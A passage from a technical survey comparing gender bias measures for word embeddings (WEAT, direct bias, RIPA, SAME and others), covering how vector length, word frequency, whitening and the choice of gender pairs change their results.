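For R, this is 0.8 × 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.95, or −0.13. The second term disappears if the vectors for the two gender words are equally long. If the vector for "she" is shorter than the one for "he", the second term lowers the score of every word that has a positive cosine with "she", whether or not the word is closer to "he". Words for people, which are usually fairly close to both pronouns, would shift more than a word like "granite". The vectors for real gender words do differ in length, partly because length varies with word frequency.

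### WEAT is also a projection

WEAT seems to do without a gender direction, since it only compares average cosines. But Schröder and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that it has one implicitly. Rescale every male word to length one and call the average of the resulting vectors m̂. Do the same for the female words to get f̂. The average cosine of w with the male words is then w · m̂ / |w|, because an average of inner products equals the inner product with the average. Subtracting the female part gives

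s(w) = w · m̂ / |w| − w · f̂ / |w|

= w · (m̂ − f̂) / |w|

= |m̂ − f̂| × cos(w, m̂ − f̂)

The WEAT word score is therefore the target word's cosine with one direction, multiplied by the length of the vector that defines that direction. In the example, this vector is m̂ − f̂ = (0.8, 0.6) − (0, 1) = (0.8, −0.4). It has a length of 0.89 and points 27 degrees below the direction that the other two rules use. Q's cosine with it is 0.32, so Q's word score is 0.89 × 0.32 = 0.28.

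Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, the highest WEAT word score any target word can reach with these gender words is |m̂ − f̂|. The SAME score is the target words' average absolute WEAT word score divided by this maximum.

Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit, extends the derivation to whole groups of target words. If all vectors have length one, the WEAT test statistic is

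S = (sum of the vectors in X − sum of the vectors in Y) · (m̂ − f̂)

WEAT takes an inner product of two directions, for example one from arts to science and one from female to male. Direct bias uses only the second direction. Responsibly suggests that this difference explains why WEAT seems to be a deeper measure and why direct bias is easier to remove.

Subtracting from every target word its projection on m̂ − f̂ would make every WEAT word score zero, and therefore S too, whatever the direction between the two groups of target words. S can remain nonzero after hard debiasing because the debiasing removes a different direction, such as a principal component, or because the test uses other gender words, such as first names.

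### What rescaling fixes

If all five vectors in the example have length one, "he" becomes (0.8, 0.6) and "she" becomes (0, 1). The difference between them is now the same as WEAT's own direction, and the disagreements vanish:

| Score with unit vectors | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT word score | −0.40 | +0.28 | −0.13 |
| Cosine with "he" minus "she" | −0.45 | +0.32 | −0.14 |
| RIPA | −0.45 | +0.32 | −0.14 |

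WEAT's scores haven't changed, because cosines don't depend on vector length. The other two rules now give identical scores, equal to WEAT's divided by 0.89. Under all three rules, Q is the most male word and P is the most female.

Rescaling the gender words and rescaling the target words solve different problems. If only the gender words are rescaled to length one, the RIPA scores are −0.45 for P, +0.45 for Q and −1.34 for R. The signs now match WEAT's, but R moves from the most male score to the most female, because its long vector magnifies its score in either direction. If only the target words are rescaled to length one, RIPA equals the cosine with the original difference, and both still give R the opposite sign from WEAT.

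The signs match whenever the two gender words' vectors are equally long, even if their length isn't one, because WEAT then divides both by the same number.

Relative norm distance (RND), which compares distances, behaves similarly. At the original lengths, its scores are −2.47 for P, −1.37 for Q and +0.63 for R. Q's score is negative because Q lies closer to "she" than to "he", whereas all three rules give Q a positive score. With unit vectors, the RND scores are −0.89, +0.62 and −0.28, which have the same signs and order as the other scores.

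### When direct bias and WEAT are equivalent

Zhang and colleagues say that direct bias and the WEAT word score are equivalent and treat them as a single rule, "DB/WA". Du and colleagues use the same name and define the rule as a difference of two cosines. In both papers, "direct bias" therefore refers to the WEAT word score.

The equivalence holds for a single gender pair if the two word vectors are rescaled to the same length before subtraction. It also requires each word's signed cosine, whereas direct bias, as Bolukbasi and colleagues define it, averages absolute values over a list of words. Schröder and colleagues likewise say only that the two definitions match in the simple case of one pair, and note that the definitions combine target words differently.

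Even under these conditions, the two scores are proportional but not equal. Zhang and colleagues get an exact match because their formula for direct bias, w · (m − f), leaves out the division by the length of m − f. For unit vectors, that length is one only if the two gender words have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. For a fixed pair, the length is the same for every target word, so it affects neither the signs nor the order of the scores, but it does affect comparisons between pairs. If two gender words have a cosine of 0.92, their difference has a length of 0.4, so a target word with a cosine of 0.3 with that difference gets a DB/WA score of 0.12. If the gender words had a cosine of 0.5, a target word with the same cosine of 0.3 would get 0.30.

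The sizes of scores from different rules are even harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues scored 48,088 words in the Google News vectors with each of the ten gender pairs from 2016. The standard deviation was 0.053 for DB/WA, 0.239 for RIPA and 0.431 for the neighbourhood score. A score of 0.1 is almost two standard deviations from zero under DB/WA, but less than half of one under RIPA. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the early draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) rely on relative scores because, they write, similarities between word vectors "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation".

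### Combining several gender words

With more than one gender pair, the rules can give different results even if every vector has length one. WEAT averages the differences between the paired word vectors without normalizing them, so pairs whose words lie further apart get more weight. Averaging RIPA over pairs gives each pair the same weight.

Suppose the words of one gender pair are 0.4 apart and those of another are 1 apart. A target word has a cosine of 0.20 with the first pair's difference vector and −0.10 with the second's. Its average RIPA is 0.05, so the word leans male. Its WEAT word score is the average of 0.4 × 0.20 and 1 × (−0.10), which is −0.01, so the word leans very slightly female.

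This also explains why WEAT, unlike RIPA, doesn't need matched pairs. The full-length differences average to m̂ − f̂ however one pairs the words, but scaling each difference to length one first makes the result depend on the pairing.

Papers that use the same rule may still combine the pairs differently. In their RIPA experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues average the scores of the ten pairs and then take the absolute value. If a word scores +0.3 with one pair and −0.3 with another, the two scores cancel out, whereas taking absolute values first would make them average 0.3. George and colleagues compute RIPA for each gender pair and report the minimum, median and maximum across ten embeddings trained with the same method. This takes more space than reporting an average but shows how much the scores vary.

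Small changes in how one averages can also change the direction. Responsibly describes building a direction by rescaling the sum of each gender's vectors to length one and then subtracting, and states that the result matches WEAT's direction up to a factor. That is true only if the two sums are equally long. Otherwise the directions differ, for the same reason that the directions from the original and the rescaled "he" and "she" differ.

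### Combining several target words

WEAT compares two groups of target words, while direct bias averages absolute values. Either method, or a plain signed average, can be used with any of the word scores. In the example with unit vectors, the three cosines with the gender direction average −0.09, and their absolute values average 0.30.

The name of a measure doesn't always show which method a paper uses. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* calls its measure WEAT, but scores the words for home, work and politics separately instead of contrasting two groups of target words. It repeats the calculation many times with domain and gender words drawn at random from the original lists to test how much the results depend on the choice of words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes another measure that doesn't contrast two groups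 of target words, the average projection of a list of neutral words on the male–female axis, which earlier researchers correlated with regional gender gaps. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) uses the signed cosine for a single word but the average absolute cosine for a list, so its scores for individual words do not average to its score for the list.

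Whether to divide by the length of the target word's vector matters more when words are combined. The average RIPA of P, Q and R at their original lengths is 1.33, and R accounts for three quarters of it, mostly because its vector is long. Schröder and colleagues argue in their 2021 draft that each word should have the same weight, which favours dividing by length. They also note that some applications, such as document clustering, may compare vectors by cosine and so ignore length. They add that nobody has established how much the information in vector length affects fairness in use.

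Schröder and colleagues' argument is compatible with keeping vector length in RIPA, because measures with and without length have different uses. RIPA suits comparing an embedding with its training text, while cosine is closer to what a system does when it ranks or groups words by cosine.

The table lists the rules as originally defined, along with SAME, RND and the neighbourhood score. The second column gives the score for one target word w and one gender pair.

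| Rule | Score for one word and one pair | Lengths it divides by | Several gender words | Several target words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | cos(w, m) − cos(w, f) | Target word and each gender word | Average cosine with each list | Difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation |
| Direct bias | Absolute value of cos(w, m − f), raised to the power c | Target word and pair difference, after rescaling all vectors to length one | Principal component of the pair differences | Average |
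| RIPA | w · (m − f), divided by the length of m − f | Pair difference only | Principal component, or average over pairs | No fixed method; average absolute value in the original experiment |
| SAME | Absolute WEAT word score, divided by its maximum | Target word, each gender word and the difference of their averages | Difference between the two average unit vectors | Average |
| RND | Distance from w to f, minus distance from w to m | None | Average vector for each gender | Sum or average of signed scores |
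| Neighbourhood score | Share of male-leaning neighbours minus share of female-leaning neighbours | Depends on the rule that classifies the neighbours | Depends on the rule that classifies the neighbours | No fixed method |

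## Does WEAT overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh and colleagues say they have proved that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias", and they recommend RIPA instead. The first of their two propositions shows that WEAT can give a neutral word a gender association, but the error can be towards either gender and can also hide a real association. The second shows that the effect size is meaningless when each group of target words contains only one word, but Caliskan and colleagues did not use it that way. An experiment with shuffled text provides stronger evidence against WEAT, because the scores still depended on how common the words were.

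### A neutral word with a nonzero score

The first proposition concerns an SGNS embedding with one male word m, one female word f and a target word w. It makes three assumptions:

- The target word is unbiased in the text, so its PMI with m equals its PMI with f.
- The embedding reproduces the PMI table exactly, and context vectors are a fixed multiple of word vectors. RIPA's link to word counts requires the same conditions.
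- The squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the log of the word's frequency.

From the first two assumptions, w has the same inner product with m as with f. If we call this shared value q, the WEAT word score is

s(w) = (q / |w|) × (1/|m| − 1/|f|)

This is zero if m and f are equally long, which under the third assumption means that they are equally frequent. If one is more common than the other, a word with no gender association in the text gets a nonzero score. (The proposition says "if and only if", which overlooks the case where q is zero and the lengths don't matter.)

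Suppose "he" has length 2 and "she" has length 2.5, and a neutral target word of length 3 has an inner product of 1.5 with both. Its cosines are 0.25 with "he" and 0.20 with "she", so its WEAT score is +0.05. If the shared inner product is −1.5 instead, the WEAT score is −0.05, but RIPA is zero in both cases.

The same mechanism can conceal a bias. Suppose another target word has a vector of length 3, whose inner product is 1.5 with "he" and 1.875 with "she". The word leans female in the text, and its RIPA is negative. But both of its cosines are 0.25, so WEAT scores it as neutral. The proposition therefore proves that WEAT makes errors, but not that they exaggerate bias.

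Even the sign of the error is hard to predict. In the SGNS equation, a word that occurs with both pronouns as often as expected by chance has a negative q, because of the − log k term. But in trained embeddings, word vectors tend to point in broadly similar directions, so their inner products are mostly positive.

Ethayarajh and colleagues add that direct bias can overestimate bias for the same reason. This is true of Bolukbasi and colleagues' version, which rescales every vector to length one before subtracting. If the gender direction is instead computed by subtracting the vectors at their trained lengths, a word with equal inner products with the two gender words is at right angles to that direction, so its direct bias is zero.

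How much this matters depends on how unequal the gender words are. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the problem often goes unnoticed because most gender words have a counterpart of roughly equal frequency, such as "man" and "woman". Valentini and colleagues counted the words from the WEAT test for mathematics and arts in the English Wikipedia of 2021:

| Male word | Occurrences | Female word | Occurrences | Male count divided by female count |
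|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 11,815,189 | she | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| him | 1,811,552 | her | 3,720,408 | 0.49 |
| his | 9,603,118 | hers | 5,706 | 1,683 |
| son | 541,828 | daughter | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| man | 443,881 | woman | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| brother | 287,544 | sister | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| male | 181,471 | female | 282,159 | 0.64 |
| boy | 124,326 | girl | 141,616 | 0.88 |

"Boy" and "girl" are similar in frequency, but "his" is well over a thousand times as common as "hers". The male word is more common in five pairs and the female word in three, so some of the errors may cancel when WEAT averages over the lists.

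### Do frequent words have longer vectors?

The first proposition requires only that vector length change with frequency. Which gender the error favours also depends on whether common words have longer or shorter vectors, and published theories differ on this. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite two of them in support of a linear relationship without mentioning that the slopes have opposite signs. Squared length rises with log frequency in Arora and colleagues' model, which treats text as a random walk through topics, but falls in Ethayarajh and colleagues' own theory.

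Their derivation for SGNS starts from the inner product of a word's vector with its own context vector. This equals λ|w|², because the context vector is λ times the word vector. The SGNS equation sets it to PMI(w, w) − log k. If a share ρ of the words found near w are further occurrences of w, then PMI(w, w) is log ρ − log p(w), where p(w) is the word's overall frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore get

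λ|w|² = log ρ − log p(w) − log k

Doubling a word's frequency lowers the right-hand side by 0.69. The formula can't hold for the most common words, though, because it would give them a negative squared length. "The" makes up about 5.9% of English text. With k = 5, the formula gives it a positive squared length only if more than 29% of the words near "the" are also "the".

*Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) traces the disagreement to the two models' assumptions about word frequency. Arora and colleagues' model has no separate term for how common each word is, so the vectors must encode it, and frequent words get longer vectors. SGNS compares each co-occurrence count with the count expected by chance, which already accounts for frequency. The length of a word's SGNS vector then reflects how much the words around it differ from the text as a whole. "The" occurs near almost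 everything, so its vector should be short, while a specialised word like "isotropy" should have a long one.

Their proof supports a falling relationship for SGNS, but it assumes that each word's vector and context vector are identical. It also measures length with a formula that weights some directions more than others, so it does not directly describe Euclidean length.

Vector length depends on a word's contexts as well as its frequency. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, created artificial words that had the same contexts as a real word but different frequencies. Vector length changed with frequency, but words with longer vectors than others at one frequency mostly had longer vectors at other frequencies too. Two equally common gender words can therefore have vectors of different lengths.

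For GloVe, the same kind of derivation gives

λ|w|² = log(number of times w occurs near w) − 2b_w

where b_w is the adjustable term that GloVe learns for each word. If the count in this formula is proportional to the word's frequency, its log rises by one for each unit of log frequency. The result then depends on how quickly b_w rises. If it also rises by one, as in the conjecture that makes GloVe's RIPA match SGNS's, squared length falls just as it does in SGNS. If b_w rises by less than a half, squared length increases with frequency.

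*Swivel* (2016), which introduces another embedding method, reports that GloVe's learned terms correlate highly with word frequency. A correlation does not give the slope, so the direction remains unknown. Yokoi and colleagues examined the 500 most frequent words in a pretrained GloVe embedding and found that vector length came to reflect how informative a word is after they transformed the vectors using word frequencies. We therefore can't assume that GloVe follows the SGNS pattern.

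For SGNS, then, theory suggests that more frequent words have shorter vectors, at least among words common enough to be well trained. For GloVe, it hasn't been established whether more frequent words have shorter or longer vectors. A researcher who has the embedding doesn't need a general rule, because the error in the first proposition depends only on the vector lengths of the chosen gender words, which are easy to compute.

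### One target word in each group

The second proposition concerns the effect size when each group has one target word. If the words' scores are a and b, each score is |a − b|/2 from their mean, so this is also the population standard deviation. Dividing a − b by it gives 2 or −2, unless the scores are equal and the effect size is undefined. With the sample standard deviation, which Caliskan and colleagues used, the result is about 1.41 or −1.41. Either way, the size of the result doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

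The p-value is just as uninformative. Two words can be split into two groups in only two ways, the original and its reverse. If the original test statistic is positive, neither split exceeds it and p is 0. If it is negative, the reverse exceeds it and p is 0.5. If the original split is also counted, these values become 0.5 and 1, so no result with two target words could be significant.

To illustrate the problem, Ethayarajh and colleagues use pairs of words that should have no gender. The table shows their results, converted so that a positive difference means the first target word leans more male than the second.

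| Target words | Gender words | Difference in word scores | Published p-value | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | +0.021 | 0 | "Door" more male |
| door, curtain | boyish, girlish | +0.042 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| door, curtain | man, woman | −0.071 | 0 | "Door" more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | +0.063 | 0 | "Dog" more male |
| dog, cat | actor, actress | +0.075 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
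| dog, cat | manly, womanly | −0.001 | 0 | "Dog" more female |

They describe the results with p = 0 as highly significant and conclude that the choice of gender words can make almost any word look biased relative to another. The effect size means little here, since a difference of 0.001 in the last row gets the maximum value.

In the "inconclusive" rows, the difference for "boyish" and "girlish" has the same direction as the one for "masculine" and "feminine", and is twice as large. Its p-value is 0.5 only because Ethayarajh and colleagues listed "girlish" first, so the one-sided test was for a female lean. Listing "boyish" first would change the p-value to 0.

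Part of the objection remains, because the choice of gender words can reverse the result. "Door" leans male relative to "curtain" with two gender pairs and female with the third. WEAT normally averages over a list of gender words, and averaging these three differences gives −0.003, which is almost zero, but the effect size would still be −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report RIPA scores for these words, so the example does not show that RIPA is more stable.

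The effect size becomes more informative as the groups grow, but only gradually. If we split any list of words at random into two groups of n, the typical (root mean square) effect size over all the splits is √(2/n), using the sample standard deviation. This is 1.41 for one word per group, 0.5 for eight and 0.28 for twenty-five. With eight words per group, as in the three gender tests, chance alone will therefore often produce what psychologists call a medium effect. In this sense WEAT does exaggerate bias, since short lists produce large effect sizes even when the groups do not differ. The permutation test guards against mistaking such an effect for a real difference, provided that the groups contain enough words.

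### What the significance test leaves out

Ethayarajh and colleagues' objection that WEAT's p-value ignores co-occurrence counts is strongest for single words. In a larger group, the p-value includes some of the uncertainty from low counts, because random errors in the target words' vectors make their scores vary more, and this makes significance harder to reach. Errors in the gender words' vectors affect every target word at once. If an error moves "she" closer to words about the arts, the scores of all the arts words shift together, and reshuffling the target words can't detect the error.

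*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, by Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, makes a different criticism, arguing that WEAT creates false confidence by treating averages as single observations. WEAT averages each target word's cosines with all the gender words, then divides by the standard deviation of these averages. Averages vary less than the individual cosines, so the effect size is larger than it would be if WEAT divided by the standard deviation of the cosines.

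They support the argument with a simulation in which no bias exists. It compares two groups of eight target words with two lists of eight words, drawing every cosine from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. They deliberately picked an unusual split of the words in one sample, which gave an effect size of 1.27. A plot of the individual cosines showed no obvious difference between the groups. They then simulated 10,000 new samples and report that about 38% had an effect size at least as extreme.

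That percentage does not follow from the set-up they describe. If all the cosines are independent and normally distributed, so are the sixteen word scores, and an ordinary t-test calculation gives the share. Fewer than 1% of samples should have an effect size beyond 1.27 in either direction. A share of 38% corresponds to an effect size of about 0.46. The permutation test also remains valid when cosines are averaged. If the target words are interchangeable, it gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of samples, however many cosines go into each score.

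A more serious problem is that real target words are not independent. "Algebra", "geometry" and "calculus" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Eight such words provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones, but the permutation test treats both sets the same way. It also keeps the gender words fixed, so a significant result applies to those gender words and might change with others.

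Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose modelling the individual cosines instead and adding neutral words for comparison. They tested this on gender words and stereotyped occupations in the Google News and GloVe vectors. Occupations stereotyped as male and as female were about equally close to the gender words, and both were much closer than neutral words such as "hamburger". For the mathematics and arts test in an embedding of Reddit text, they saw no reason to think the distances differed systematically. These results do not show that the differences in word scores are zero, but they support the authors' view that the differences are often small compared with the variation between individual words.

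### Shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues tested WEAT in a setting where every association should be zero. They took the 2021 Wikipedia, with about 1.7 billion words, and made five copies with all the words in random order. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but removes any tendency to appear near "he" or "she". They trained SGNS and GloVe vectors on each copy, computed the WEAT word score for 222,144 target words using the sixteen gender words in the table of frequencies, and averaged each word's five scores.

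The scores still depended on frequency. In both embeddings, common words leaned male on average, and the lean grew with frequency. When the average score in each frequency band was divided by the band's standard deviation, the lean was large for words with about 10,000 occurrences or more. These words make up only about 5% of the vocabulary but include most everyday words. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS.

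The pattern was similar in unshuffled Wikipedia, which suggests that common words there lean male partly for reasons unrelated to what the text says about men and women. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the difference in frequency between the male and female words. According to the table, the male words occur 24.8 million times and the female words 8.4 million times.

This shows up as bias where there is none, but again the error does not always make bias look larger. A male shift makes bias look larger for common words that lean male in the text and smaller for those that lean female. The WEAT effect size is partly protected because a shift cancels out when it affects both groups of target words equally, but not when the words in one group are much more common than those in the other.

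The experiment also shows a different problem from the one in the first proposition, which assumes that the embedding fits the PMI table perfectly. In shuffled text every PMI is about zero, so an SGNS embedding could fit the table by giving all words the same vector. All cosines would then be 1, and every WEAT word score would be 0. The frequency effect must therefore come from the way real training departs from a perfect fit.

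Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* that, in embeddings of shuffled text, common words were more similar to one another than to rare words. Common target words would therefore tend to lie closer to the more common pronoun. The dependence on frequency remained in all 78 training configurations of SGNS, GloVe and FastText, a method that builds word vectors from fragments of words. It also remained when they used Euclidean distance instead of cosine.

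They also changed the frequency of "he" in real text. They deleted sentences containing "he" at random until its count fell from 11.8 million to one million, then 100,000 and finally 10,000, while the count of "she" hardly changed. Random deletion should leave the kinds of words that occur near "he" the same on average. But the bias scores changed, and the change depended on the embedding:

- In SGNS, common target words became more female-leaning as "he" became rarer, while scores for other words stayed about the same.
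- In FastText, words of all frequencies became more female-leaning, until at the lowest count of "he" every word leaned female on average.
- In GloVe, common target words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved towards the rarer one.

The effect in GloVe was strong enough to reverse rankings. When "he" was rare, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler".

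Valentini and colleagues compared the WEAT word score with a PMI score, the log ratio of co-occurrence probabilities computed directly from the text. The PMI score pools all eight words on each list. For a single gender pair, it is the ratio that RIPA approximates in SGNS. In the shuffled text, the PMI score did not clearly depend on word frequency, although it was shifted slightly toward male at all frequencies. It was noisier for rare words, and because it measures only direct co-occurrence, it misses associations that a word acquires through synonyms or shared contexts.

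The PMI score's good performance does not guarantee that RIPA performs well, because RIPA matches the log ratio only if the embedding fits the counts well. The shuffling experiment shows what happens when it doesn't. Valentini and colleagues tested the WEAT word score and the PMI score, but not RIPA. There is reason to expect that RIPA would also be affected, because when Valentini, Sosa and colleagues rescaled all the vectors to length one, the directions along which they varied most still separated common words from rare ones. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" could therefore contain a frequency component. If so, common target words would project onto it whether or not the score divides by the length of their vectors. Running the shuffling test on RIPA would require only the vectors that Valentini and colleagues' method already produces.

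### Whitening the vectors first

Another possible source of error is that word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions. Two random words then tend to have a positive cosine, and a few directions with a lot of variation can dominate the result. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tried to correct this with whitening, which subtracts the average vector from every word vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening.

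Only two of the seven models were static embeddings: a 100-dimensional GloVe model trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news, and the 300-dimensional Google News word2vec vectors. The other five were contextual models. Across all 70 model-test combinations, 12 results lost significance and 10 gained it, so the error seemed to go in both directions. In the static embeddings, however, four of the 20 results lost significance, none gained it, and 19 of the 20 effect sizes fell. The table shows the gender tests.

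| Test | Embedding | Effect size before | p-value before | Effect size after | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | GloVe | 1.72 | 0.00001 | 1.63 | 0.00001 |
| Career and family | word2vec | 1.89 | 0.00001 | 1.81 | 0.00001 |
| Mathematics and arts | GloVe | 1.28 | 0.0020 | 1.27 | 0.0023 |
| Mathematics and arts | word2vec | 0.97 | 0.0233 | 0.09 | 0.4353 |
| Science and arts | GloVe | 1.09 | 0.0091 | 0.94 | 0.0280 |
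| Science and arts | word2vec | 1.14 | 0.0100 | 0.59 | 0.1263 |

This is the best evidence that WEAT overestimates bias in static embeddings, but only if the whitened vectors represent meaning better than the originals. Ono and colleagues checked this by comparing cosines with human judgements of similarity. For GloVe, whitening improved the match on all three benchmarks, raising the correlation on one of them from 0.477 to 0.586. For word2vec, it made the match slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other two.

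The gender results therefore held in the embedding that whitening clearly improved, but two of them disappeared in the other. The word2vec vectors were also fairly evenly spread before whitening, with an average cosine of 0.059 between random pairs, compared with 0.192 in GloVe. Whitening shrinks the directions with the most variation, whatever they represent. If gender is among them, whitening will weaken a real association along with any distortion.

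The result may also depend on the kind of whitening. For the static embeddings, Ono and colleagues gave each sampled vocabulary word equal weight, so a rare word counted as much as "the". Yokoi and colleagues compared equal weighting with weighting by frequency. On a test of sentence similarity, equal weighting raised GloVe's score from 46.2 to 52.2 but lowered word2vec's from 57.0 to 56.0. Frequency weighting raised GloVe's score to 66.9 and word2vec's to 66.5. Running WEAT on vectors whitened with frequency weighting would better indicate whether the word2vec results for mathematics and science were inflated.

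## Whether the rules agree about individual words

Changing the gender pair changes whether a word scores as male or female much more often than switching between WEAT and RIPA does. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2020 by scoring 320 professions in the Google News vectors with each of the ten gender pairs from 2016. They compared the WEAT word score, RIPA and the neighbourhood score, which depends on how many of a word's nearest neighbours lean male or female. They treat direct bias as the same rule as WEAT, so the WEAT results below apply to both.

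### Measuring agreement with kappa

Zhang and colleagues treat each combination of a rule and a gender pair as an annotator who labels every profession male or female. Two annotators who guess will still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 words, and each labels 60 words male. By chance they would both choose male for 36 words and both choose female for 16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28) by the maximum possible above chance (1 − 0.52 = 0.48), which gives 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators.

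The table gives the main results. Every figure is a kappa except those in the second row, and each figure from the third row on is an average over the ten gender pairs.

| Test | WEAT word score | RIPA | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the ten gender pairs | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Pair changes that move a score by over one standard deviation | 69% | 66% | 71% |
| Gender pair in lower case or capitalised | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
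| Profession in singular or plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profession in lower case or capitalised | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profession in lower case or all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Match with the true gender of animal words | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Match with the stereotyped gender of traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With two labels, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 means that two gender pairs give the same label to at least 72% of the professions on average. But only about a quarter of the professions got the same label from all ten pairs under WEAT or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbourhood score. For example, "surgeon" leans male under RIPA with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man".

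A change of sign may not matter if the score was close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues also compared how far the scores moved with each rule's standard deviation across common words. At least two-thirds of the pair changes exceeded one standard deviation. That is surprisingly high, because two unrelated draws from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time. The scores of professions must be spread much more widely than those of ordinary words, which is plausible for words that describe people. A movement of one standard deviation is therefore smaller relative to the spread of profession scores than it sounds.

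The rules agreed more when the gender pair stayed the same. WEAT and RIPA had an average kappa of 0.83, ranging from 0.64 with "woman" and "man" to 0.96 with "female" and "male". The neighbourhood score agreed less with both, at 0.48 with WEAT and 0.49 with RIPA. The choice of gender pair therefore deserves more thought than the choice between WEAT and RIPA.

### RIPA's claim to be robust

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that the choice of gender pair hardly matters for RIPA. For example, they write that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible impact. When Zhang and colleagues tried that replacement, the direction of RIPA's gender bias changed for 91 of the 320 professions (28%).

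However, the claim assumes a perfectly fitted embedding and pairs with roughly the same difference vector. The difference vectors of the ten standard pairs vary much more than that. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 between them, whereas two pairs that formed a perfect analogy would have a cosine of 1. The ten pairs clearly have something in common, though, because unrelated words gave an average of 0.00.

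If target words were spread evenly in all directions, two gender directions 60 degrees apart would give opposite signs to one in three of them (60/180). Slightly fewer of the professions get opposite signs. For evenly spread words, keeping the proportion below one in twenty would require directions less than 9 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed more about the professions.

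The experiment does not contradict RIPA's mathematics, but it shows that the mathematics has little practical value on this point. Ethayarajh and colleagues had themselves given "king" and "queen" as an example of a pair that should satisfy the condition. RIPA was also no more stable than WEAT, whose kappa across pairs was slightly higher.

Better training would probably not solve the problem, because different gender pairs also give conflicting results in the text itself. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) ranks words by a gender score computed from co-occurrence counts in the PILE, a large collection of text used to train language models. Rankings based on "her" and "him" correlated strongly with those based on "her" and "his". But rankings based on "aunt" and "uncle" or "mummy" and "daddy" correlated negatively with those from most other pairs, and rankings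 based on "wife" and "husband" correlated negatively with those from several. One likely reason is that people write "his wife" and "her husband", so "wife" often appears in sentences about men. Even in a perfectly fitted embedding, the log ratio of co-occurrence probabilities that RIPA recovers would therefore depend on the gender pair.

Rare pairs also cover fewer words, because a word has a score only if it occurs at least once with each member of the pair. Only 5,173 words occurred with each of "aunt" and "uncle". Pronouns covered the most words.

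### Plurals and capital letters

The WEAT word score, computed with "she" and "he", is male for "surgeon" but female for "surgeons", although making a word plural should not change its gender stereotype. Zhang and colleagues tested whether scores agree across word forms, using the 230 professions for which the Google News vectors contain a plural, a capitalised and an all-capitals form. Agreement was moderate for plurals and capitalised words and only fair for words in all capitals.

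The neighbourhood score was the most stable of the three here, although it was the least stable when the gender pair changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to shared neighbours. "Surgeon" and "surgeons" lie near many of the same words, so their neighbourhoods contain a similar mix of male- and female-leaning words even if their own projections differ in sign.

Capitalising the gender words also changed the results. Agreement between the capitalised and lower-case forms was good for "she" and "he" (0.80 under RIPA) but close to zero for "gal" and "guy" (0.03 under WEAT and 0.04 under RIPA). Capitalisation can change a word's meaning: "Guy" is a first name, and "john" can mean a toilet. It would be strange if words with different meanings gave the same scores. This explains some of the disagreement, but the result for plurals is harder to justify.

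### Animals and personality traits

Scores can agree and still be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tested them on 13 pairs of animal names whose gender is known, such as "hen" and "rooster". Because half the words are male and half female, a kappa can be converted into accuracy. The average kappas correspond to 71% correct for WEAT, 67% for RIPA and 58% for the neighbourhood score, compared with 50% for guessing. With the pair "woman" and "man", the neighbourhood score classified even "bull" as female.

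The test is harsher than it looks, though, because some of its words are not clearly gendered. The male list includes "dog", "lion", "leopard" and "tiger", which usually refer to animals of either sex, and the female list includes "duck" and "goose". "Drone" and "ram" have other common meanings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for words like "lion". The three rules might do better with a cleaner list, but their ranking might not change, since all three were tested on the same words.

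The stereotype test used traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire that lists qualities considered desirable in men (such as "assertive") or in women (such as "compassionate"). Adding related forms like "assertiveness" gave 27 male and 31 female words. Each of the three rules was right about 59% of the time on average. The gender pair again mattered more than the rule. Every rule was right about 73% of the time with "mother" and "father", but barely better than guessing, or slightly worse, with "woman" and "man".

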